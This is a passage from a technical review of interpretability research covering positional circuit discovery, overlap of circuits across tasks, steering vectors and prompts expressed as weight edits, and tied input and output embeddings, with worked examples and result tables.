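Haklay and colleagues align such prompts with a dataset schema, which is an ordered list of roles such as "subject" or "first name". The roles divide each prompt into spans of consecutive tokens, one span per role, so "War" and "Black Plague" can fill the same role despite their different lengths. PEAP scores the edges between actual tokens, adds up the scores between the same two spans, averages over the prompts, and selects edges between spans. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers expand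 each selected edge back into all the token-level edges it represents.

Scores within a span keep their signs when added, so they can still cancel. If head A's +3 and −3 fall on two tokens of one name, the head's score for that span is again 0. IOI prompts in which Mary comes before John also need a different schema from those in which John comes first, unless both names go into a single span, which mixes their effects.

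Either a person or a language model can write the schema. The group had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft three versions from small samples of prompts, merge them, and apply the result to each prompt. In a second version of the method, Claude also received a list of the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer. On Greater-Than, the list helped Claude separate the century from the last two digits of the starting year, as the human schema did. Without the list, Claude put all four digits into one span, and the resulting circuits were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones.

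### Smaller circuits in a larger graph

Haklay and colleagues tested Greater-Than and IOI on GPT-2 small, and IOI and Winobias on Llama-3-8B. Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide who a pronoun refers to, such as a doctor or a nurse. They found each circuit using 500 prompts and tested it on 500 others. Their main measure, hard faithfulness, is how often the circuit and the full model predict the same next token.

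On all of these tasks, the positional circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than the pooled ones. On Greater-Than, they had "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" for similar faithfulness. Positional circuits are smaller partly because an edge that matters at only one position of a 12-token prompt has to stay in a pooled circuit at all 12. Circuits from the schemas that Claude made using the list of important tokens were about as faithful as those from human schemas, and slightly more so for IOI on Llama-3-8B.

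The results were less clear-cut on Winobias. The experiment used only prompts that Llama-3-8B answered wrongly, in line with the stereotype, but some small circuits often gave the correct answer. The biased answer returned as the circuits grew. This effect was especially strong in the positional circuits. A small circuit can therefore behave quite differently from the model it came from.

Positional circuits come from a much larger graph than circuits with one node per component. GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges with one node per component, counting a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. With one node per component at each position, it averages about 593,000 edges on the IOI prompts, 18 times as many. Llama-3-8B's positional graph has about 25.7 million edges for IOI and up to 33.8 million for Winobias.

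The schema has drawbacks too. The researchers dropped prompts that Claude failed to divide properly, up to 10% of a dataset. They ran the procedure three times per task and kept the run with the most usable prompts. In one of the discarded runs, only 55.1% were usable. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama-3-70B met their standard for applying a schema. Whoever designs the schema also decides in advance which differences between positions can appear in the circuit.

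Splitting heads by position doesn't always give a more faithful circuit. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a method that divides each activation into the part that came from a chosen head and the rest, then carries both parts forward through the network. The method can treat a head as one node or as one node per position. Their most faithful IOI circuit was split by position and contained 0.4% of the possible nodes. For Greater-Than and for completing Python documentation, whole heads gave the most faithful circuits, with 5.5% and 31.3% of the nodes. These percentages are of different totals, because splitting multiplies the number of possible nodes. Hsu and colleagues selected heads rather than edges, which may be why their Greater-Than result differs from that of Haklay and colleagues.

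### Circuits that overlap across tasks

A component can also serve several tasks. Li and Subramani looked for circuits in five models with up to 4 billion parameters in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Their six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They took the top 10% of components for each prompt, and defined a task's circuit as the components in that top 10% for at least half of its prompts. They then repeated the search with individual MLP neurons as the nodes.

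Overlap here is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With a refined version of EAP, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits that two different methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

To test whether a circuit was specific to its task, they set its components or neurons to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more for circuits of whole components, but by 29.4 points more for circuits of neurons. However, neuron circuits were much less consistent across prompts. At the median, a task's circuit included 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt but only 3.9% of the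 neurons.

Some of the overlap between component-level circuits follows from the size of the nodes. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and for addition nearly all of them were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. The measured overlaps in the Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, with identical circuits for logic and IOI in one case. The other models' circuits contained more heads but still overlapped substantially.

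Other studies show more separation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) finds limited overlap between circuits for arithmetic and for language tasks, and a circuit from one group performs poorly on the other. Even variants of one task can have different circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the average overlap between the variants' circuits was 0.30 to 0.66 for the top 5% of edges. In one case, a circuit recovered 39% of the model's performance on another variant, while that variant's own circuit recovered 93%.

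Li and Subramani also added their scores across positions. Two tasks could therefore appear to share an MLP block when one uses it at the digits of a sum and the other at a name. Comparing the tasks position by position would be difficult, because no obvious schema aligns a sum with a sentence about Mary and John. The last token is an exception, since the model makes its prediction there in both tasks, so it would be reasonable to start by comparing only that position.

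### One mechanism or several

A head used at two positions of a prompt counts as two mechanisms with shared weights, since it has a separate output variable at each position. A head used for two tasks at the same position is still one mechanism, because its output there is one variable with one equation, and a sum and a science question are just different inputs to that equation.

Three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. When the model is about to answer, one of them directs 34% of its attention to the digits in an addition problem and 47% to the names in an IOI sentence. The head seems to perform the same general operation in both tasks, finding the relevant tokens. This evidence is only suggestive, because attention patterns show where a head reads from but not what its output does.

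The answer may be different for the other 14 components shared by all six circuits, which were MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, each with its own equation and weights, so two tasks can use the same block but rely on different mechanisms inside it. Merullo and colleagues had earlier found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit were also used for a task about coloured objects. Researchers have read such results as evidence that two tasks share an algorithm, but Li and Subramani object that a shared component may be one that every task needs.

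The neuron results suggest that the tasks are partly separable. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26–31% on these tasks, although the circuits for most pairs of tasks shared almost no neurons. A neuron can matter to a task without ranking in the top 10% for half of that task's prompts, and removing hundreds of neurons may also do some general damage.

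These ablations are equivalent to weight edits, like the ablations of whole units in the image generators. If the addition circuit were removed from the saved model, the model would therefore do worse on the other tasks too. An experimenter who overrides activations can instead switch the circuit off for addition problems alone.

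## Steering vectors and prompts rewritten as weight changes

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a language model's activations to change what the model writes, for example to make its tone more formal. One common way to compute this vector is to subtract the average activations on casual text from the average activations on formal text. In the simplest case, steering is also a weight edit, as was ablating a unit everywhere in an image generator. Researchers have recently tried to turn prompts into weight edits too. Whether steering or a prompt can be rewritten as a weight edit depends on how the desired shift in activations varies from one token to the next.

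### One vector at every position

Suppose a linear layer computes y = Wx + b at each token position, where the bias b is a stored vector that the layer adds to every output. If an experimenter adds a steering vector v to every output, the result is

Wx + b + v = Wx + (b + v).

A layer with the same matrix and the bias b + v would compute the same output. The two interventions give the same result at every position, on every text, and for a vector of any size. An experimenter who likes the new tone could store b + v as the layer's bias and stop adding v.

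Researchers often add steering vectors to the residual stream after a layer rather than to the output of a matrix. The equivalence still holds if the MLP ends in a linear step. The residual stream after the layer is mₜ + MLP(mₜ), so adding v to this sum is the same as adding v to the MLP's output.

No change to the shared weights is equivalent to a steering vector that acts at only some positions. If the experimenter adds v only at the fifth token, a new bias would shift the output at every token, and a new matrix couldn't treat equal inputs differently. Some models mix information about position into x, which might let an edit come close. Steering only the tokens that a model generates has no exact equivalent for the same reason. A new bias would also shift the prompt tokens, and attention could carry those changes forward.

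### When one matrix can produce several shifts

Now suppose the experimenter wants a different shift at each use. The inputs are x₁, …, x_K, the shifts are δ₁, …, δ_K, and the question is whether a single matrix change ΔW satisfies ΔWxᵢ = δᵢ for all of them. It exists exactly when every linear dependence among the inputs also holds among the shifts:

if c₁x₁ + … + c_Kx_K = 0, then c₁δ₁ + … + c_Kδ_K = 0, for any numbers c₁, …, c_K.

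The condition is necessary because multiplying the first equation by ΔW gives the second. It is also sufficient. We can choose a largest possible set of linearly independent inputs and define ΔW to map each of them to its desired shift. Every other input is a linear combination of these, so ΔW maps it to the same combination of their shifts. By the condition, this combination equals the input's desired shift.

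The inputs x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1) are linearly independent, so a matrix change can produce any two shifts δ₁ and δ₂. The matrix has δ₁ as its first column and δ₂ as its second. If x₂ = 2x₁, then δ₂ must equal 2δ₁. A matrix change can't add the same nonzero tone vector at both of these inputs, because that would also require δ₂ = δ₁, and both equations hold only when the shifts are zero.

A bias removes this obstacle because it acts like an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. The two inputs become (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1), which are linearly independent. With three evenly spaced inputs, such as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), the middle shift must still be the average of the other two. In general, when a layer has a bias, the shifts must satisfy only those linear dependences among the inputs whose coefficients add up to zero.

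Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, have no biases in their MLPs. Without a bias, changing a weight matrix can add the steering vector v to the matrix's output for every input x only if some direction d satisfies dᵀx = 1 for all x. In that case, adding the rank-one matrix vdᵀ to the weights produces the change. If no such d exists, the experimenter has to add a bias vector to the model or accept an approximation.

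Even when an exact ΔW exists, it may be a bad edit, because nearly dependent inputs that need very different shifts cause large shifts for other inputs. For example, to shift the output by (1, 0) for the input (1, 0.01) and leave it unchanged for (1, 0), ΔW needs an entry of 100, which would shift the output for (0, 1) by (100, 0). If x has 4,096 entries, any 4,097 inputs are linearly dependent, so the shifts for a long enough text must satisfy constraints for an exact ΔW to exist, whatever the text is about.

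### Steering rules that fit into weights

To match an activation intervention on all possible inputs, the shift has to be a linear function of the layer's input, plus a constant if there is a bias. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, designed a steering method around this restriction. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to score an activation x for some property, using squares and products of its entries:

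f(x) = xᵀPx + pᵀx + c

Zhu and Khalili steer by moving the activation x in the direction that raises the score fastest, 2Px + p. With strength α, the steered activation is (I + 2αP)x + αp. If x came from a linear layer with weights W and bias b, replacing W with (I + 2αP)W and b with (I + 2αP)b + αp gives the same result. They prove that, among smooth scores, only polynomials of degree two or less give a steering rule of this form. A more complicated score would require extra computation on every run.

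They tested the method on questions that invite common misconceptions, using the output of one attention head in Llama-2-7B. Their main score multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. It was 20.4% with the shift that depends on x and 13.5% when they replaced this shift with its average. They conclude that the benefit comes from adapting to the input. But a difference-of-means vector, which is also constant, scored 18.8%, only 1.6 points below the shift that depends on x.

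Zhu and Khalili also note that their translation fails when I + 2αP is applied to the residual stream. This changes the part of the stream that the skip connection carries past the layer, and that part has no weight matrix to edit. A constant vector avoids the problem because it can be added to the MLP's bias.

Another approach gives up exact equivalence on purpose. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a steering vector v and convert it into rank-one edits of individual attention heads and neurons. If v has length 1 and a component has weights W and input h, the edit adds

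λ · (vᵀWh / ‖Wᵀv‖) · v

to the component's output. The number vᵀWh is how much the component already writes along v, and λ sets the strength and sign of the edit. If a head writes 3 along v at one token and 0 at another, ordinary steering shifts both tokens equally, while the edit shifts only the first.

Sun and colleagues report that, at equal accuracy on unrelated tasks, their edits outperformed the best of three steering methods by an average of 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening a model's written reasoning. The edits are clearly a different intervention from the steering they came from. However, they differ in both responding to the input and acting on selected components, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

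### A prompt as a weight change at one token

A prompt such as "Use a formal tone" changes a model's later activations through attention, without changing any weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that changing the MLP's weights can reproduce this effect exactly at any one token.

Let a be the vector that reaches the MLP's first matrix W at that token when there is no prompt, and a′ the vector that reaches it when there is one. The task is to find a Δ for which (W + Δ)a = Wa′. One solution is

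Δ = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying on the right by a produces aᵀa = ‖a‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves Δa = W(a′ − a), as required. Of all the matrices that satisfy this equation, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It is a rank-one edit and exists whenever a is not zero.

In a transformer layer, the skip connection also carries a past the MLP, so the layer's output would still lack the difference a′ − a unless it is added to the MLP's final bias. A prompt's effect at one token is therefore equivalent to a rank-one matrix edit plus a steering vector. Dherin and colleagues suggest that fact editing and steering use the same mechanism that models use to adapt to prompts. The shared algebra is weak evidence for that, because a rank-one matrix can map any nonzero vector to any other, whatever the reason for the change.

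They checked the formulas on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt. With new weights in every layer and no prompt, the intermediate outputs matched the originals to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to designs without biases, including Gemma, Llama and Falcon. Gemma multiplies the MLP's output by a stored scale vector, and changing that vector can replace the missing bias.

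Goldwaser and colleagues then asked Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. They removed the prompt and recalculated the weights before every new token, so that the weights reproduced the effect of the prompt and all the words generated so far. With 32-bit numbers, the edited model produced the same token as the prompted model every time. With a less precise 16-bit format, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because the formula for the scale vector divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable formula restored full agreement.

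These are untied edits, since each set of new weights applies to only one token in one text. To calculate them, the experimenter first has to run the model with the prompt and record a′. Replacing a with a′ would have the same effect on the MLP as changing W, so the weight change is another description of an activation patch. The formula would also work if something other than a prompt had changed a. Goldwaser and colleagues say the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer carries out such weight updates when it reads a prompt.

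Each token added to a prompt adds a step to the corresponding weight change, and Dherin and colleagues write these steps as gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way, so their experiment is more informative than the algebra. In the straight-line task, the weight changes derived from the prompt pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning the model on the same examples.

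### Merging the changes into one edit

A weight edit that permanently replaces a prompt has to reproduce the prompt's effect at every token. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. At one token the prompt changes (1, 0) to (1, 2), a shift of (0, 2). At another it changes (2, 0) to (2, 1), a shift of (0, 1). The second input is twice the first but its shift is half as large, so no single change to W produces both shifts.

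Dherin and colleagues say that, for transformers in general, no single weight change can represent a prompt exactly. The reason is the softmax in attention. Without it, the prompt's contribution at each token is one fixed matrix times the token's query vector, so the contributions follow the same linear dependences as the queries. The softmax makes each contribution a nonlinear function of the query, and the contributions no longer follow those dependences.

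Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, therefore look for the best compromise. They run the model on a set of examples with and without the instruction, and record the shift δᵢ = aᵢ′ − aᵢ at each token. The new bias term is the mean of these shifts, which has the smallest total squared error of any constant vector. The matrix change M minimises

‖Ma₁ − Wδ₁‖² + … + ‖Maₙ − Wδₙ‖².

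If the inputs span the whole space, the unique solution is

M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

The second factor plays the same role as C⁻¹ in the edits of image generators and facts. In the two-token example, the inputs span only one direction, so many choices of M minimise the error, and the smallest has no effect on the other direction. This M shifts the first token by (0, 0.8) and the second by (0, 1.6), whereas the prompt shifted them by (0, 2) and (0, 1), so the edit reverses which token moves further.

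Mazzawi and colleagues point out that the mean of the shifts is the steering vector people already compute by averaging the difference between two sets of activations. This supports using that vector as the best constant approximation to the shifts, though its accuracy depends on how much they vary.

In practice the group works through the layers in order, often over several steps, and can add a penalty that keeps the matrices small. Because Gemma has no bias to change, they put the mean shift into the MLP's last matrix, which is a further approximation. They compared Gemma 3 1B with a written instruction to the edited model without it:

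| Task | Original with instruction (%) | Edited without instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translating a French word into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translating a Spanish word into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital, or the reverse | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up a word in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, and the others count correct answers. Ten examples were enough to make the arithmetic edits. On another task, rewriting rude comments politely, the edited model left 6.2% of the comments toxic, compared with 6.7% when the model was given the written instruction instead. But the edited model's rewrites were less similar to the reference versions, scoring 62.2 compared with 68.1.

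The edited model performed comparably to prompting on translation, but it lost about two-fifths of the original model's accuracy on capitals. Mazzawi and colleagues describe both results as highly comparable to prompting. A possible reason for the drop is that arithmetic and translation instructions require much the same shift at every word, whereas each country needs a different answer. But the model could already produce many of the capitals, so the edit only had to elicit them, and the paper doesn't establish why it often failed.

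For the dictionaries, the instruction was the list of entries, so the edit had to store new information. Accuracy fell sharply when the questions were worded differently from those used to make the edit. It was 83.3% with four entries and 42.7% with 32. New wording produces new inputs, and the fitting procedure controls the shift only on inputs that resemble the old ones. None of these tests covers unrelated text, where the original prompt would be absent but the edit would still act on every token.

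### Small weight changes and small activation changes

Prompts lead from activations to weights. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, go the other way and ask when steering can do the work of fine-tuning. They study the gated MLP found in most current language models:

MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They derive how the output changes when h shifts by a small Δh, and when fine-tuning slightly changes the three matrices. To first order, ignoring squares and products of the small changes, the two expressions have the same structure, with (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h in the second replacing W_gΔh and W_uΔh in the first. Fine-tuning also adds the term (ΔW_d)m, where m is the input to the last matrix. A shift added after the MLP can supply this term.

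A scalar example without the nonlinear function shows how the match works. Let y = (g·h)(u·h), with g = u = 2 and h = 1, so that y is 4. Raising g to 2.1 gives 4.2. The equivalent shift in h under the first-order formula is 0.025, which gives 4.2025. If g doubles to 4, y becomes 8, but the formula's shift of 0.5 gives 9. Adila and colleagues call the link "local and first-order" and warn that it may fail for large changes.

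The right shift also depends on the input. At h = 2, raising g to 2.1 takes y from 16 to 16.8, and matching this takes a shift of about 0.05, twice the earlier one. A constant steering vector therefore can't reproduce even a small change to g. This is why Adila and colleagues let the shift depend on h. In their main experiments they replace h with h + W₂W₁h after every layer, where W₁ reduces h to eight numbers and W₂ expands them back to the size of h.

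Across six benchmarks of reading, reasoning, mathematics and list processing, this method's average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The group claims that it consistently beats LoRA, a popular method that trains low-rank weight changes. Its average accuracy was higher than LoRA's for the two smallest models, but on Qwen 3 4B, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the steering method scored 0.9 below.

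They also trained a version with one fixed vector per layer, which amounts to a bias change if it acts at every token. The table gives its average accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, in percentage points, beside that of the smallest version whose shift depends on h:

| Model | Fixed vector | Shift that depends on h |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
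| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Adapting the shift to the input helped in three of the four models, although the adaptive version also had slightly more parameters. Making the shift nonlinear in h added little in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, which Adila and colleagues take as support for their first-order analysis. But a shift can be linear in h and still be large, so the result doesn't show that the changes were small enough for the analysis to apply.

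The two methods can also reach similar accuracy while producing different functions, and Adila and colleagues prove that they can't always produce the same one. For example, suppose a layer computes x + F(x), where F(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is −1 for an input of −1, and 2 for an input of 1. Fine-tuning the weight on F changes only the second output, because F is 0 at the first input. Scaling the layer's whole output multiplies both by the same number. Neither method alone can change the outputs to −2 and 2, but setting the weight on F to 0 and then doubling the output does.

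Weight changes and activation shifts tended to learn the same thing when trained together. Forcing the two to write in perpendicular directions helped in some cases. On a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-3-1B scored 24.4% with the combination and 23.8% with the better of two LoRA settings, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 31.1% with the combination and 31.8% with LoRA alone.

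## One matrix for reading and predicting tokens

When a language model reads and predicts tokens with one matrix, the two uses compute different functions, unlike repeated uses of a convolutional filter or an MLP layer, which compute the same function on different inputs.

### Two jobs for one table

A language model reads a token by looking up its row in the input embedding matrix. To predict the next token, it scores each candidate by taking the dot product of the final vector h with the candidate's row in the output matrix, or unembedding. With tied embeddings, both are the same matrix E, so the scores are Eh. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

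Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying after testing it on recurrent networks. In their large network, tying cut the parameter count from 66 million to 51 million and lowered perplexity on test text from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the tied network fitted its training data less closely but generalised better.

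In recent model families, usually only the smaller models tie their embeddings. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter model ties them, while the 8-, 14- and 32-billion models have separate matrices. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes the same split between a 3-billion model and its 8- and 14-billion counterparts, and explains that without tying, embeddings would make up too much of the smallest model. That model has a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and 3,072 numbers per row, so one table takes about 400 million parameters and two would take about 800 million. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as untied.

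### Changing one row

A toy model has three tokens, each with a two-dimensional row: "tea" is (1, 0), "cup" is (0, 1) and "milk" is (0, 2). Instead of real layers, it swaps the two numbers in the row of the token it has just read. After "tea", h is (0, 1), so the scores are 0 for "tea", 1 for "cup" and 2 for "milk".

Now change the row for "tea" to (2, 1):

| Token just read | Score of "tea" | Score of "cup" | Score of "milk" |
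|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 0 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 4 |
| "cup" | 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "milk" | 2 → 4 | 0 | 0 |

The scores of "cup" and "milk" after "tea" change because the model now reads "tea" differently, and the scores of "tea" after "cup" and "milk" change because the model also scores "tea" differently as a possible next token. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the other tokens become less likely even where their scores stay the same. After "cup", the probability of "tea" rises from 58% to 79%.

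Both roles affect the score of "tea" after "tea". Changing only the vector that the model reads would raise this score from 0 to 1, as would changing only the row that it scores with. Changing both raises it to 4, so the interaction term is 2.

In a real transformer the effects spread further. Attention can carry the altered vector for "tea" to any later position, and the model scores "tea" at every position of every text, including texts that never mention tea.

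### Overriding one role

An experimenter can separate the two roles in a single run by overriding activations. To change only reading, they replace the looked-up vector (1, 0) with (2, 1) at one occurrence of "tea". The scores for the next token are then 1, 2 and 4. The model still uses the old row to score "tea" and to read every other occurrence of it.

To change only prediction, researchers overwrite the score itself, for example by raising the score of "tea" after "cup" from 1 to 2. No other score changes in that step. If the model is generating text, it may now output "tea" and read it next, but that is an ordinary causal effect of the changed score.

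To reproduce the whole predictive side of the row edit, the experimenter has to add (1, 1) · h to the score of "tea" at every position, because the new row exceeds the old one by (1, 1). The amount added varies with h and is 1 after "tea" or "cup" and 2 after "milk".

Some models also allow a weight edit that affects only prediction. *Beyond Weight Tying* (2018) describes a tied output layer with scores Eh + b, where b holds one extra number per token. Raising the number for "tea" by 1 doesn't change the shared row. After "tea" and "cup", this edit has the same effect as the row edit has through the output layer, but after "milk" the effects differ.

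### Which role shapes the matrix

During training, a tied row receives the sum of the gradients from its two roles. Press and Wolf worked out both parts for a single prediction. The reading role contributes a gradient only to the row of the token just read. The scoring role contributes one to every row:

(pₖ − 1)h if token k comes next, and pₖh if it doesn't,

where pₖ is the probability that the model gave to token k. Training therefore moves the correct token's row towards h and all the others away from it. Press and Wolf inferred that a tied matrix should come to resemble an untied output matrix more than an untied input matrix. To check, they compared the distances between pairs of words in each matrix. In their large network, the tied distances had a correlation of 0.77 with the untied output matrix and 0.45 with the input matrix.

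Their argument concerns one prediction at a time, but a modern training step may cover millions of tokens, so common tokens receive gradients from both roles at nearly every step. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same bias appears in transformers. It compared three pairs of models, with one tied and one untied model in each pair.

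Nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same coordinates. When Lopardo and colleagues directly compared the rows for the same token, the similarity was close to zero. They therefore used least squares to fit a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied one, then measured the average cosine similarity between matching rows. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the Qwen3 models, whose rows have different lengths, they counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours the two matrices shared.

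| Tied and untied model | Similarity to untied output | Similarity to untied input | Neighbours shared with output | Neighbours shared with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.719 | 0.525 | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 | 40.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | n/a | n/a | 71.0% | 36.6% |

The tied matrix was closer to the output matrix in every pair. A rotation, a stricter map than least squares, gave the same ordering for OLMo (0.669 against 0.420).

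None of the pairs isolates the effect of tying. The two OLMo runs used different versions of their training data, the Qwen3 models differ in size, and the group had only one training run of each model. These confounds matter less than they might seem to because both similarities in a row of the table come from the same two models, so a difference in data should lower both.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that some of the gap between 0.719 and 0.525 reflects noise in the input matrix rather than the effect of tying. Untied input matrices change slowly, so a rare token's row may keep much of its random starting value, and no map can align random numbers with anything. Every comparison involving OLMo's untied input matrix gave a fairly low figure, including 0.574 for its similarity to the same model's output matrix.

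Some features of token vectors also don't depend on tying. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of words such as "run" in six models, some tied and some untied. In both kinds, these were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or punctuation, not related words such as "running".

### Turning up one role during training

To find the source of the bias, Lopardo and colleagues first tracked how fast the input and output matrices change in a model that keeps them separate. After 20,000 steps of training, the rows of OLMo-1B-0724's output matrix had a cosine similarity of about 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. The group then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradient from each role before the program added the two. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the total gradient size came from the scoring role and 30%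 from the reading role.

Next they multiplied the reading role's gradient by 5 throughout training. If g_in and g_out are the gradients from reading and scoring, a simple training step changes the matrix by

−η(g_out + c · g_in),

where η is the step size and c is normally 1. Setting c to 5 is neither an activation intervention nor an edit to a chosen weight. It changes how much one use influences the weights as they develop. The weights stay tied throughout, so the model still reads and scores with the same matrix at every step. An untied edit shows what one use does in the trained network, whereas this experiment shows how much that use shaped the network.

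A single weight w can illustrate the difference. Suppose reading works best at w = 0 and scoring at w = 10, and the total error is ½w² + ½(w − 10)². Ordinary training settles at w = 5. If the reading gradient is multiplied by 5, training settles where 5w + (w − 10) = 0, or about w = 1.67. Both roles use this value, which is better for reading and worse for scoring. The total error rises from 25 to about 36, because the scaled update no longer follows the gradient of the error.

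In OLMo-1B the effect was much smaller. After 10,000 steps, Lopardo and colleagues measured these similarities to the untied matrices at the same stage of training:

| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Reading gradient × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

The changes are in the expected direction, but the group's conclusion that the balance of gradients determines which role dominates seems too strong. Starting from shares of 30% and 70%, multiplying the reading gradient by 5 would have raised its share to 68% if nothing else had changed, yet the matrix still resembled the output matrix far more than the input matrix. The experiment supports a causal influence but leaves most of the bias unexplained. With one run per setting, the change of 0.006 could also be due to chance.

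Performance didn't improve consistently. Perplexity on a standard text collection rose from 35.71 to 36.64. Accuracy went up on some tests, such as OpenBookQA (25.6% to 27.8%), and down on others, such as BoolQ (57.6% to 54.8%).

### Training with two tables

Testing whether tying makes a model worse requires training tied and untied versions on the same data. Luo, Cai and colleagues did this with small models in *Onóna* (2026). At 142 million parameters, untying added 39 million parameters but raised the loss by 0.009. Two tied runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.008 apart, so the increase isn't clear evidence that untying hurts, but there was no sign that it helps either. At 330 million parameters the difference was 0.003, again in favour of tying. Lopardo and colleagues recommend untying for models above roughly a billion parameters, where a second table adds relatively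 little to the model's size. The models in *Onóna* are too small to test that advice.

Luo and colleagues propose a design with two tables, A and B, which both read and score. The model reads the average of a token's two rows, and mixes the predictions that it gets from scoring with A and with B. To see which role benefits from the second table, they trained four versions from scratch:

| | Scoring with A only | Scoring with A and B |
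|---|---|---|
| Reading A only | 0 (baseline) | +0.0072 |
| Reading the average of A and B | −0.0073 | −0.0200 |

The figures are changes in loss, so negative numbers are better. The two separate effects almost cancel, so nearly all of the joint improvement is an interaction of about −0.02. Unlike the interaction terms calculated by hand earlier, this one includes the effects of training, since each version learned its own weights. Its size is uncertain because it depends on four runs with a single seed.

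### Reading activations through the output matrix

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes an activation from an earlier layer, applies the usual final rescaling and then the output matrix. This produces token scores as if the remaining layers didn't exist. Researchers use it to see which token the model seems to be predicting partway through.

In a tied model, the lens compares the activation with the same rows that the model used to read the text. Before any layer has run, the vector for "tea" in the original three-token example is (1, 0), and the lens gives "tea" a score of 1 and the other tokens 0. "Tea" gets this score because its row matches itself, not because the model predicts a second "tea". So when the lens shows the current token in the early layers of a tied model, that is weak evidence of a prediction.

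The match isn't guaranteed either. The vector for "cup", (0, 1), gives "cup" a score of 1 but "milk" a score of 2, because the row for "milk" is longer. In *Rethinking Weight Tying*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing a matrix doesn't make scoring the reverse of reading. If we score the vector (1, 1) and then add up the rows, weighted by their scores, we get (1, 5). To always recover the original vector, EᵀE would have to be the identity matrix.

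Gu and colleagues propose a form of tying that guarantees this reversal. It lowered the loss when they continued training existing Granite and Qwen3 models, but raised it for all three model sizes they trained from scratch. They also report small angles between the input and output directions of ordinary tied models. But the method they describe compares a tied matrix with itself, which should give an angle of zero, so it is unclear what these figures measure.

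Tying also complicates comparisons of a model before and after a weight edit. Once the row for "tea" is changed to (2, 1), the lens gives "tea" a score of 1 instead of 0 for the same activation, (0, 1). To find out whether the edit changed the activations, a researcher should apply the old matrix to both versions of the model.

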